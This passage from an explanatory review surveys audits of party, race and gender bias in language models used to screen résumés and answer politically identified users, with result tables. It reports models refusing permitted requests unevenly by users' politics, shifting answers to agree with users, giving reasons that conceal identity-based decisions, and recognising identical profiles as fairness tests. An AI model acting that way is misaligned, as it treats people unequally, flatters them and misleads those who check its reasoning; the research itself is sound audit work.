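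Veldanda and colleagues also tried adding an equal opportunity employer statement to the prompt. It nearly eliminated Claude's pregnancy gaps, which fell from 28, 30 and 45 points to 2, 5 and 4. The party gaps did not fall. They were 48, 40 and 34 points, and the decision gap in IT rose from 22 points to 42. One possible reason is that American employers' statements usually list the attributes protected by federal law, which do not include party, and a model could treat the list as complete.

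### Summaries and the Alpaca test

Some recruiters use software to shorten résumés before anyone judges them. Veldanda and colleagues imitated this by having each model summarise the résumés and then classify its own summaries. Most summaries left out the candidate's party. Depending on the job category and the type of name, GPT-3.5 kept it in 2% to 13% of summaries and Claude in 18% to 38%. Bard kept it in 20% to 36% of the summaries it wrote, but for 10% to 30% of the résumés that stated a party, it returned a message about blocked content instead of a summary. The classification results exclude those candidates. In real screening, an applicant whose résumé the software blocks might be dropped from the pool.

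None of the three models had a significant party gap when summaries replaced full résumés, partly because some summaries omitted the line stating the candidate's party. If a fifth of Claude's IT summaries keep that line, and it has an effect only in those summaries, a 47-point gap shrinks to about 9 points.

Omitted lines can't fully explain why the summaries led to so little bias, though. Claude kept the pregnancy line in at least 80% of its summaries, yet its pregnancy gap was significant only for teaching. Veldanda and colleagues also looked separately at the summaries that kept the added lines and found little evidence of bias there either. They guess that a summary makes the relevant information easier for a model to pick out, which is plausible but untested. Relatively few summaries kept the party line, so a moderate gap among them would have been easy to miss.

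A short text does not in itself prevent a party gap, at least in a weak model. Alpaca, a small model built on Meta's LLaMA, could not process a full résumé, so Veldanda and colleagues gave it summaries written by GPT-3.5. They added the personal details afterwards, so the candidate's party was always included. Alpaca showed a significant party gap, along with gaps for pregnancy and maternity leave.

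Researchers can inspect the probabilities Alpaca assigns to each possible next word, which the commercial models did not allow. Veldanda and colleagues used these probabilities in a method called contrastive input decoding to look for reasons behind the gaps. The method compares two prompts, here the same résumé with and without the added line, and at each step picks the word whose probability differs most between them. Both prompts ended partway through a sentence calling the résumé unsuitable, leaving the model to give the reason. One continuation was that the candidate belonged to the Republican Party, which "may be a conflict of interest for some employers".

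This continuation shows that Alpaca could connect being a Republican with being unsuitable, but it is weak evidence that the connection caused its yes-or-no answers. The prompt had already described the candidate as unsuitable, and the method is designed to bring out whatever the added line changes. Veldanda and colleagues note that such reasons appeared only some of the time, but they give no count and no example of what the Democratic line produced.

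### What the task can and cannot show

Matching a résumé to a job category differs from choosing whom to hire. The model had no job description, no competing candidates, and no limit on how many people it could accept. A model that accepts every qualified teacher in this task might still rank the Democrats above the Republicans when there are only five interview slots. A model with a large gap between the parties in this task might show a smaller one when given a detailed job description.

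However, the simple task makes the result harder to excuse in one respect. Supporting the Republicans does not change whether a résumé is a teacher's, whereas an employer choosing between applicants might argue that party work is relevant to judgement or discretion. By the experiment's own standard, every party gap among suitable candidates therefore consists of mistakes.

The word "appropriate" in the prompt makes this result a little harder to interpret. A model might take it to mean "properly written" and mark the résumé down for containing a political declaration. That would explain a penalty for mentioning any party, but not why Claude penalised one party so much more than the other.

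Veldanda and colleagues compared the two parties only with each other, so the size of the penalty for mentioning any party is unknown. They had the data to measure it, because the models had already classified the same résumés without any added line, and the pregnancy and parental leave comparisons used those answers. Since the code and data are public, someone could still work out whether Claude was rewarding Democrats, penalising Republicans or penalising both.

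Another limitation is that real résumés rarely state a party outright. A model may react more strongly to such an unusual sentence than to more common signs of politics, such as a campaign job or a student political club. A 47-point gap for an explicit declaration could be much smaller for "Treasurer, College Republicans", or just as large if the model is responding to the party's name.

The statistical analysis has two flaws with opposite effects. Fisher's test treats the Democratic and Republican résumés as two unrelated groups, although they are the same résumés with one word changed. This makes real gaps harder to detect, so a paired test might have given stronger evidence for Bard's 7.4-point gap in teaching. The analysis also counts each résumé four times, once per name, so the 120 IT résumés become 480 for each party. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

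For the first Claude, neither flaw matters much, because chance would almost never produce a 47-point gap even with 120 résumés. For Claude 2, they could change the conclusion. A gap of 6.7 points in 120 pairs might mean that 8 résumés passed only as Democrats and none only as Republicans (*p* of about 0.008 on a paired test), or that 14 passed only as Democrats and 6 only as Republicans (*p* of about 0.12). The published gaps don't show which case occurred.

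Scraped résumés also differ in education, experience and skills, whereas Gao and colleagues constructed their candidate profiles to match within each pair. Differences in quality among the scraped résumés could not have created the gap between parties, because every résumé appeared in both a Democratic and a Republican version.

The variety among résumés adds noise when the test ignores the pairing. It also makes the reported gap an average over very different candidates. Party might matter a great deal for a borderline teacher and not at all for an outstanding one, and the published figures would not show this. However, real applicant pools are also varied, and constructed profiles can't reproduce that.

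### Studies since 2023

Searches up to early December 2026 found no later experiment that states a candidate's party and records a language model's decision in hiring, admissions, lending, housing or grading. It therefore appears that nobody has published a test of party bias in the models employers can buy now. The searches barely covered political science journals or parties outside the United States, so such a study may exist.

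In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of people for decisions including promotions, university places, mortgages and rentals. One scenario asked the models to choose between two political candidates based on their op-eds, but the study varied only gender and ethnicity, not party. In the gender experiment on favourable outcomes, the models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time, so a party audit that uses pairs would have to show each pair in both orders.

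A more recent audit could easily be extended to party. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applicants for a loan, a final job interview and an apartment. The applications varied in gender, race, age, citizenship and education, giving 32 combinations, and each model rated each combination ten times per setting, for a total of 17,280 ratings. Adding a line about Democratic, Republican or non-political volunteering would triple the total to 51,840, which software could still handle easily.

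However, the hiring scenario would need a weaker applicant for a preference for one party to show clearly. Chupilkin's applicant met every essential requirement and had strong performance ratings, and the average score was 94.7 out of 100, which left little room for scores to differ by party.

Other studies touch on politics without testing a candidate's party. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) compares résumé scores for applicants from Democratic and Republican states. Minority applicants scored significantly higher only in the Democratic group, and the bias against Black men seemed greater in the Republican one. The comparison tests how the effects of race vary by region, and where someone lives is a poor proxy for their party. It also covers only five states and counts Georgia as Republican based on the 2020 presidential election, although Joe Biden narrowly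 won the state. The study describes the result as only suggestive.

*Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) comes closer to testing a choice between people. It simulates a social psychology experiment in which language-model agents choose whom to associate with. The agents preferred people who shared their political beliefs to people of the same race. But they had been instructed to hold those beliefs, and an employer's screening model normally has no such instructions. The finding is therefore more relevant to what might happen if a company told its model to act as a hiring manager with particular politics.

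The closest housing equivalent is *Silenced Biases* (2025), a benchmark for biases that models' refusals can hide. Its groups include political ideologies, and its topics include housing applications. However, the housing items use short descriptions such as "a successful housing applicant", and ideology is not the same as party, so the benchmark could help someone design a rental audit but could not replace one.

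There is no newer audit of party, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives a reason to be careful about extrapolating from the old one. Karvonen and Marks reused the IT résumés from the 2023 experiment, except for nine very long ones, but varied only race and gender. For party, they only cite Veldanda and colleagues. Their models showed almost no bias when given a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Differences in interview rates of up to 12 points appeared when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

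Veldanda and colleagues also used a bare prompt. With a realistic prompt, Bard's small party gaps might have disappeared, and Claude's large gaps might have grown or shrunk. Karvonen and Marks also tested a subtler signal, an alumni group listed under "Affiliations" and linked to a historically Black or a mostly White college, and the models they tested responded to it. The same line could name a student political club to test for party affiliation.

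## How party effects compare with race and gender effects

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude had large party gaps, while none of the three main models had a detectable race or gender gap. The difference may partly reflect the experiment's design, which stated party in a sentence but only hinted at race or gender through a name. There are more audits of race and gender than of party, and several cover models from 2026. They show how large the race and gender gaps are now and how easily the form of the question changes them.

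### Race and gender gaps in résumé screening

Gao and colleagues published the broadest audit in June 2026. Fourteen models from eight developers each judged matched profiles for 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The table shows gaps in percentage points, with positive gaps favouring White or male candidates and negative gaps favouring Black or female candidates. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero. The second column gives the share of candidates each model passed in the race test. Models are listed in rough order of release.

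| Model | Passed (%) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
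| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58 | −0.40* | No data |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2023 and the only one that clearly favoured White and male candidates. GPT-3.5 showed no race gap in the 2023 party experiment, but a two-point difference would be very hard to detect with 334 résumés. Every later model had either no clear gap or a gap in the other direction. The race gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are weak evidence, because neither remains statistically significant after correcting for testing fourteen models.

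One model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general. The reversal is better supported, since it appears in models from seven developers even after the correction. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused it, but the sizes of the gaps follow no simple trend. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest race gap in the table, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released four months later, has almost none.

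Gaps of a few points can still matter. Claude 3 Haiku passed only about a quarter of candidates, so its gender gap of 5.80 points means it passed roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. The men's rate is 0.79 times the women's, just under the four-fifths threshold. No other gap in the table gives a ratio below that threshold.

GPT-oss-120b's race gap is close to zero only because differences in opposite directions almost cancelled out. The model gave the two profiles different answers in 2,803 of its 24,024 race pairs, or 12%. Some of those differences may be noise, because a temperature of zero does not remove all randomness. The model passed 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test. This is odd because both tests used the same prompt, so its results deserve some caution.

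Models favour women more clearly when choosing between two candidates than when scoring each one alone. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated the choice with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. A model that ignored gender in 86 of every 100 choices and picked the woman in the other 14 would produce about the same figure. When the models instead scored each CV alone from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model's difference was statistically significant.

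Rozado's January 2026 study of other decisions found a similar preference for women, but only where being chosen was good for the person. Models chose women in 56.4% of decisions about good outcomes such as promotions and mortgages. For bad outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, they chose men 51.3% of the time, which is close to even.

Audits from late 2026 complicate this pattern. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the shortlisting gap was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. To check that the design could detect a gap, they added artificial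 ones to the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The audit could therefore have missed small effects, and it used only 12 base profiles in each field.

Salary estimates, by contrast, favored men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used the same public collection of 2,484 résumés as the 2023 party experiment and made male and female versions of each. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o mini estimated $899 more for men, although it had passed more women than men in Gao and colleagues' audit.

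Part of that difference comes from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions "empathetic". Keita and colleagues then used identical descriptions for both sexes on 300 résumés. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. So a model might pass more women and still suggest lower pay for them.

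A yes-or-no test can also miss differences that a score would reveal. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found no significant overall effect of caste-associated Indian surnames in four models. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. The model still shortlisted every version, so a moderate penalty for a surname or a party probably wouldn't change the decision either.

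### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details to a hiring experiment brought out race and gender gaps. They gave eight models IT résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, all of which mentioned political orientation as well as race and gender. But the candidate's party did not vary, so the experiment couldn't test whether the instructions prevented party bias. No later version of the paper appears to have added party.

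Race gaps in the four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) were about 2 points or less with a bare prompt. The gaps grew when the researchers added a job location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points. Gender gaps followed the same pattern but were generally smaller.

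The measurable race gap disappeared when the prompt asked the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. An employer would have trouble predicting these changes from the prompt.

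Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. One of the instructions explicitly warned against favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision with the candidate's identity. One belonged to an IT specialist with a long military career. Claude called the candidate "interview-worthy despite some format issues" when the name was Tamika Williams, but rejected the same candidate,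 partly for an outdated résumé format, when the name was Todd Baker. This one difference could be chance, but Claude's interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates overall.

Reading a model's explanations is therefore a poor way to check for bias. Party bias might be somewhat easier to catch this way, since a line about party volunteering can appear in the explanation as a reason, but Karvonen and Marks did not test that.

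Their remedy was to edit the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. For race, they averaged the activations over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, using invented decision scenarios instead of résumés. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction along which the model represents race. The edit then moves every activation to the midpoint of that direction:

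v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction, with length one, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. If texts about White people average 4 along the direction and texts about Black people average 2, the edit sets every résumé to 3 along it and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

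The edit always cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the gaps that appeared when a college affiliation was the only hint of race, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This suggests the models were inferring race from the college.

The edits lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point in two of the four edited models, but by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. They also raised the share of candidates that Gemma accepted in the realistic setting from 54% to 67%, so an employer would have to check again how selective the model is. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't have. Researchers could look for a party direction in the same way, using texts about Democrats and Republicans.

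### Equal candidates and the option to abstain

When two candidates are equally qualified, it is sensible to call it a tie. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether nine models would do so. They made two copies of a résumé, reworded one without changing its qualifications, and added different signals of race and gender. A model could choose either candidate or abstain.

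For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of these pairs, GPT-5 in 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95%, while Llama 3.1 8B abstained in only 18%. Models generally abstained less often when the signal was explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a demographic group, than when it was only a name. With explicit signals, the models picked White men over an equal rival in 14% of pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

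A model that often abstains between equally qualified candidates may also abstain when one is better qualified. Llama 3.3 70B abstained in 96% of the software engineering pairs with equally qualified candidates. When one candidate had a single extra relevant qualification, it picked that candidate only about half the time and abstained in almost all the other cases. A party audit should include some unequal pairs, or auditors could mistake this kind of indecision for fairness.

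Forbidding ties can make a small preference look large. In *Beyond the Name*, nine open-weight models compared résumés that differed in a paragraph about community activities and interests. When the models had to choose, one comparison produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would count as severe adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent disparity disappeared. Scores also showed little difference, with any common ethnic effect below 0.13 points out of 100.

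The forced result can matter because an employer with five interview slots has to break ties somehow. If software breaks them, even a slight preference could decide who gets the last slot. The order of the résumés can also decide it. The models in Rozado's CV experiment chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender had. Roy and colleagues' models tended to favour the last résumé.

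Ties can also appear for reasons unrelated to fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of otherwise identical profiles, whether the names differed by race or the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Identical applications may look like a test, and stating a party could make them look more like one.

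### Why the sizes are not comparable

The first Claude's 47-point party gap and Gao and colleagues' 2.12-point race gap do not show that party matters 22 times as much as race. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that even race and gender studies of overlapping models disagree about which groups benefit, and attributes this to differences in method. Studies of party differ from studies of race in even more ways.

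The size of a measured gap depends partly on the strength of the signal. *Beyond the Name* included explicit, moderate and subtle cues to ethnicity. The models identified the intended group every time from the explicit cues, but their success rates with the subtle ones ranged from 9% to 69%. A model can't respond to a cue it misses, so a weak signal shrinks the gap even if the underlying preference is strong.

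Names usually signal race or gender more clearly than subtle cues do, but a line about volunteering for a party conveys more than a name does. It shows that the applicant supports the party, volunteers for it and chose to mention this to an employer, whereas applicants normally have to give their names.

In Rozado's experiments, stating each candidate's gender as well as giving a gendered name raised the women's share from 56.9% to 58.9% in the CV study and from 54.1% to 56.4% in the study of other decisions. A very small disadvantage for White candidates disappeared when names alone indicated ethnicity. These changes are modest and don't suggest that stating an attribute explicitly could by itself turn a gap of zero into one of 47 points, though they come from different models and tasks.

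The 2023 experiment allows a closer comparison because it also stated pregnancy outright. The first Claude's pregnancy gaps were broadly similar in size to its party gaps, so party stands out less clearly when compared with another explicitly stated attribute, although the two tests used different baselines.

Acceptance rates distort the comparison too. Suppose that a model's scores for candidates follow a bell curve and that it passes everyone above a cutoff. A signal worth a tenth of a standard deviation moves the most people across the cutoff when the cutoff is near the middle:

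| Share of candidates passed | Gap from the same preference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 points |
| 13% | 2.1 points |
| 91% | 1.6 points |

On this assumption, GPT-3.5 Turbo's race gap of 2.12 points at a 91% pass rate reflects a stronger preference than Llama 3.1 8B's gap of 3.01 points at 42%. At a 50% pass rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap would be about 5 points.

The same calculation applies to Karvonen and Marks's results, because their realistic prompts also made models more selective. Mistral Small passed 87% of candidates with the bare prompt and 40% with the realistic one. If its preference had not changed, its gap would have grown from 2 points to nearly 4. The actual gap was 11, so the added context apparently changed the preference, not just the number of candidates near the cutoff.

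Party also lacks an agreed neutral version. Audits of race usually compare other groups with White candidates, but neither party is an obvious baseline for the other. *Beyond the Name* shows how the choice of control can change the result. In forced choices against a résumé with no added paragraph, each ethnic version won between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time, while a version with a neutral paragraph won 64.8%. The ethnic cues therefore look like an advantage when compared with no added paragraph, but a slight disadvantage when compared with a neutral one.

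### What experiments on people found

Researchers have compared the effects of party and race more directly in people. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*, Iyengar and Westwood asked participants which of two high school students deserved a college scholarship. They varied the students' grades and activities, and showed some participants a party cue, such as membership of the Young Democrats, and others a racial cue, such as membership of an African-American student association (LSE, *Fear and loathing across party lines now means that for some partisan prejudice can be stronger than racial prejudice*, 2015).

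When choosing between two students, about 80% of Democrats and Republicans chose the one from their own party. Better grades did little to help the other student. According to the blog post *Partisanship Has Reduced Our Efficacy as Citizens* (2016), Democrats chose a better-qualified Republican only 30% of the time. Race had a smaller effect, and White participants modestly favoured the Black student. In a separate trust game, people gave more money to members of their own party, but race made no difference to how much they gave.

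For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2014) sent 1,200 résumés to employers advertising jobs in two American counties, one strongly liberal and one strongly conservative. Applicants who signalled the locally unpopular party received fewer callbacks than applicants who signalled no party. Those who signalled the popular party had no clear advantage over applicants who signalled none.

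These experiments show that party can strongly affect nonpolitical choices, and in the scholarship experiment it mattered more than race. They don't predict what a language model will do. Participants mostly favoured their own party, and a model doesn't belong to one, so the human results give no reason to expect a model to favour either Democrats or Republicans. Prompting a model to act as a partisan recruiter might be a closer parallel to these experiments.

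Averaging the human results can also conceal discrimination. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans judged the scholarship and each group chose students from its own party 80% of the time, each party's students would win half the awards. The decision gap would be zero even though party influenced most of the choices. Similarly, pooling Gift and Gift's two counties could make the parties look equal even if each faced a penalty in one county. An audit of models for party bias should therefore vary the employer's location and report results for each place separately.

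### What a fair comparison needs

The scholarship experiment signalled party and race through the same kind of activity, and model audits could do the same. Castleman and colleagues' award line would make a good starting point. A researcher could add one line to each résumé, keep the role and duties the same, and change only the organisation: a Democratic club, a Republican club, a Black professional association or a women's association, alongside the non-political and blank controls.

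Identical wording won't make every signal equivalent. An award from an association of White professionals would suggest racial politics more than professional merit, so a penalty for it might not be a penalty for being White. If White identity is left unstated, models may not recognize it. In Keita and colleagues' check, four models identified the White versions as White in only 8% of answers, mostly because they answered that race was unclear. The researcher should ask the tested models what each line reveals and report the recognition rates beside the gaps.

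The résumés, jobs, models and prompts should be the same for the party, race and gender signals. If the model gives scores, the researcher can set one cutoff per model and compare the gaps at the same overall pass rate. If the model chooses between pairs, it should be tested with and without the option of a tie. Some prompts should include a real company's details and a limited number of places, because Karvonen and Marks found the largest gaps under those conditions.

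The résumés should also vary in quality, partly so that the test is less obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran mixed four levels of quality and rotated the groups through them. Such a design can mislead if the groups receive different applications. In one of their side tests where this happened, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the difference was 0.01 on shared applications.

To compare party and race effects, an analysis has to test the difference between the two gaps directly. Suppose the party gap is 7 points and the race gap is 2, each with a margin of error of 6 points. The difference between them is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5 if the errors are independent. The two gaps could therefore be the same size, even though only the party gap is statistically significant.

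## How models treat requests from users who state their politics

A chatbot can treat users differently in more ways than a résumé screener can with candidates, and not all of these differences are unfair. Researchers have tested for them in much newer models than the ones they used to test the effect of a candidate's party. However, most of the experiments vary the user's ideology or view on one issue, and only a few name a party.

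### Which differences count as discrimination

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each mention their party and then send a chatbot the same request. The examples in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Example | Is it discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model writes a speech about gun laws for the Democrat but not for the Republican | Yes |
| Accommodation | The model tells each user that their own party is right about gun laws | Sometimes |
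| Lower quality or accuracy | The Republican gets computer code with more bugs | Yes |
| Harmless tailoring | Both ask how to volunteer in an election, and each gets the address of their own party's office | No |

Refusing a user's request is the model behavior most similar to rejecting a job application. It is also the behavior that the D.C. Code's ban on political discrimination in services would most plausibly cover.

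Accommodating a user's politics is harder to classify as discrimination. If a model agrees with every user about a contested question, neither party's supporters do worse than the other's, although both may understand the debate less well. The model discriminates when it agrees with one side and argues with the other. Agreeing with both sides on a question of fact is also unfair, because users whose side is wrong get a worse answer.

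Giving users worse answers because of their stated politics is the hardest outcome to justify, and they are unlikely to notice it, since each person sees only their own answer. If two users make the same request but state different politics, tailoring their answers is harmless as long as neither would be better served by the other's. Users' preferences are a poor guide to which answer serves them better, because people often like answers that agree with them.

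### Refusals

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested refusals in GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Each conversation began with a short biography of the user, followed by a request. ChatGPT had written the biographies, five for each group. GPT-4o then labelled the responses to more than 225,000 requests, counting a change of subject as a refusal. The political requests asked for one side's argument or policy, such as a defence of gun control. These were the refusal rates:

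| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| **Conservative-leaning request** | 44% | 76% |
| **Liberal-leaning request** | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5's refusals depended much more on whether a request matched the user's politics than on whether the user was conservative or liberal. It refused 42% of requests that matched and 72% of those that didn't. With the two kinds of request weighted equally, it refused conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%.

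Each row still shows unequal treatment, because the same request was refused about 30 points more often for one group. In practice, people probably ask mostly for material they agree with. If nine requests in ten match the user's politics, the overall refusal rates are about 46% for conservatives and 44% for liberals. The unequal treatment most hurts users who want the other side's arguments, such as a liberal student who has to argue against gun control in a debate.

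These rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some of 22 trial users and answered for others. This selection made differences between users easier to find.

The researchers also tested requests for information that OpenAI's terms restricted, such as how people cheat on tests. The user's politics made no significant difference to these refusals (*p* = 0.18), but age, race and gender did. GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other groups. However, two sets of biographies for the same race produced significantly different refusal rates, so some of the apparent race and gender effects may come from the particular biographies used.

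GPT-3.5 responded to proxies for politics as well. Li and colleagues compared each group's pattern of refusals across all the requests with the patterns for conservatives and liberals:

conservatism score = correlation with conservatives' refusals − correlation with liberals' refusals

The score rose with the user's age. Of the four racial groups, White users had the most conservative score and Black users the most liberal. For users who said they supported an American football team, the score tended to be higher when the team's real fans were more Republican (a correlation of 0.42). Naming a football team could therefore be enough to change which political requests GPT-3.5 refused.

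Some newer models refuse to answer conservatives more often, even when all users ask the same questions. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, created 2,700 user profiles that combined an ideology with a race, gender, age and education level. They followed each profile with the same survey questions on subjects such as abortion and the war in Gaza, and asked the model for a rating on a five-point scale. The table gives refusal rates on the first attempt.

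| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user | Neutral user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |

The gaps in refusal rates between conservatives and liberals are 13, 10 and 9 points, but the rates for neutral users suggest three different patterns. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users nearly as often as conservatives, so its gap came mainly from refusing liberals less. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, so having either leaning made a refusal more likely, and being conservative raised the likelihood more. Llama 4 Scout's refusal rate for neutral users fell between its rates for conservatives and liberals.

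Most of the other models refused fewer than 1% of the questions. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%, and its gaps between groups were all under 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often discussed an issue without giving a rating. Even after retries, it gave no usable rating for 47% of the questions from conservatives and 37% of those from liberals.

Race affected refusals too. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of questions from Indigenous users and 25% from mixed-race users, a wider gap than it showed between ideologies. In Llama 4 Scout, the gap was wider for ideology, at 10 points compared with about 8 for race. White users had the highest refusal rate of any racial group in both Llama 4 Scout (11.9%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (22.0%). Comparing these gaps slightly exaggerates the effect of race relative to ideology, because the highest and lowest of ten racial groups are likely to be further apart than the highest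 and lowest of three ideologies.

In all these refusals, the model declined to rate a political statement. Users lose little when a chatbot won't rate a statement about abortion, and the experiment doesn't show whether conservatives would face the same gap when asking for practical help.

A similar-looking result concerns the politics of the requested voice and of the politician in the story, rather than the user's. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to write false or misleading material about British elections. Most models complied. Three that often refused (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused much more often when the prompt asked for a right-wing voice than for a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the story was about a Labour MP than a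 Conservative one.

The prompts never mentioned the user's own politics. A model that refuses to write in a right-wing voice might refuse left-wing and right-wing users equally often when they ask for one, but right-wing users would probably still get more refusals overall because they are more likely to ask for it. The finding about MPs concerns the people in the stories rather than the users. If anything, the models protected Labour politicians from fabricated stories more than they protected Conservative ones.

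### A 2026 experiment with whole conversations

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how chatbots respond to users' politics. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems on five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism, and pineapple on pizza. The users had the same script except for a randomly assigned view, which they revealed over several messages. They then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Views on abortion, Catalan independence and climate change had five levels, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and view, plus 50 per system and topic in which the user revealed no view.

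Two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also scored the answers, but the main results hold with either judge alone. Timoneda defines refusal broadly. A model that described both sides of the abortion debate without endorsing either counted as refusing, although many users would consider that a good answer.

The table shows the results for abortion. The position scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and the last column gives the lowest and highest averages across the user groups.

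| System | Answers that were refusals | Average position when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 usually answered, and it shifted its position towards every user's, but it did not agree with them all equally. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives averaged out to a compromise.

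Gemma 4 refused in all 900 of its answers, so it treated every user alike. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 48 of its 139 scored answers to strong conservatives (35%) and in at most 5% of its answers to any other group. If taking a position counts as the favourable outcome, that is a decision gap of at least 30 percentage points in favour of strong conservatives. The benefit to them is less clear, because some of the positions were liberal and some conservative, and they would not have agreed with all of them.

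Grok 4.3 refused users of different political views about equally often, but the positions it took were much more favourable to conservatives. Its answers to strong conservatives averaged 0.07, which is almost complete agreement, while its answers to strong liberals averaged about 4, slightly on the conservative side of the middle. This comes closest to the discriminatory form of accommodation, in which a model agrees with only one side.

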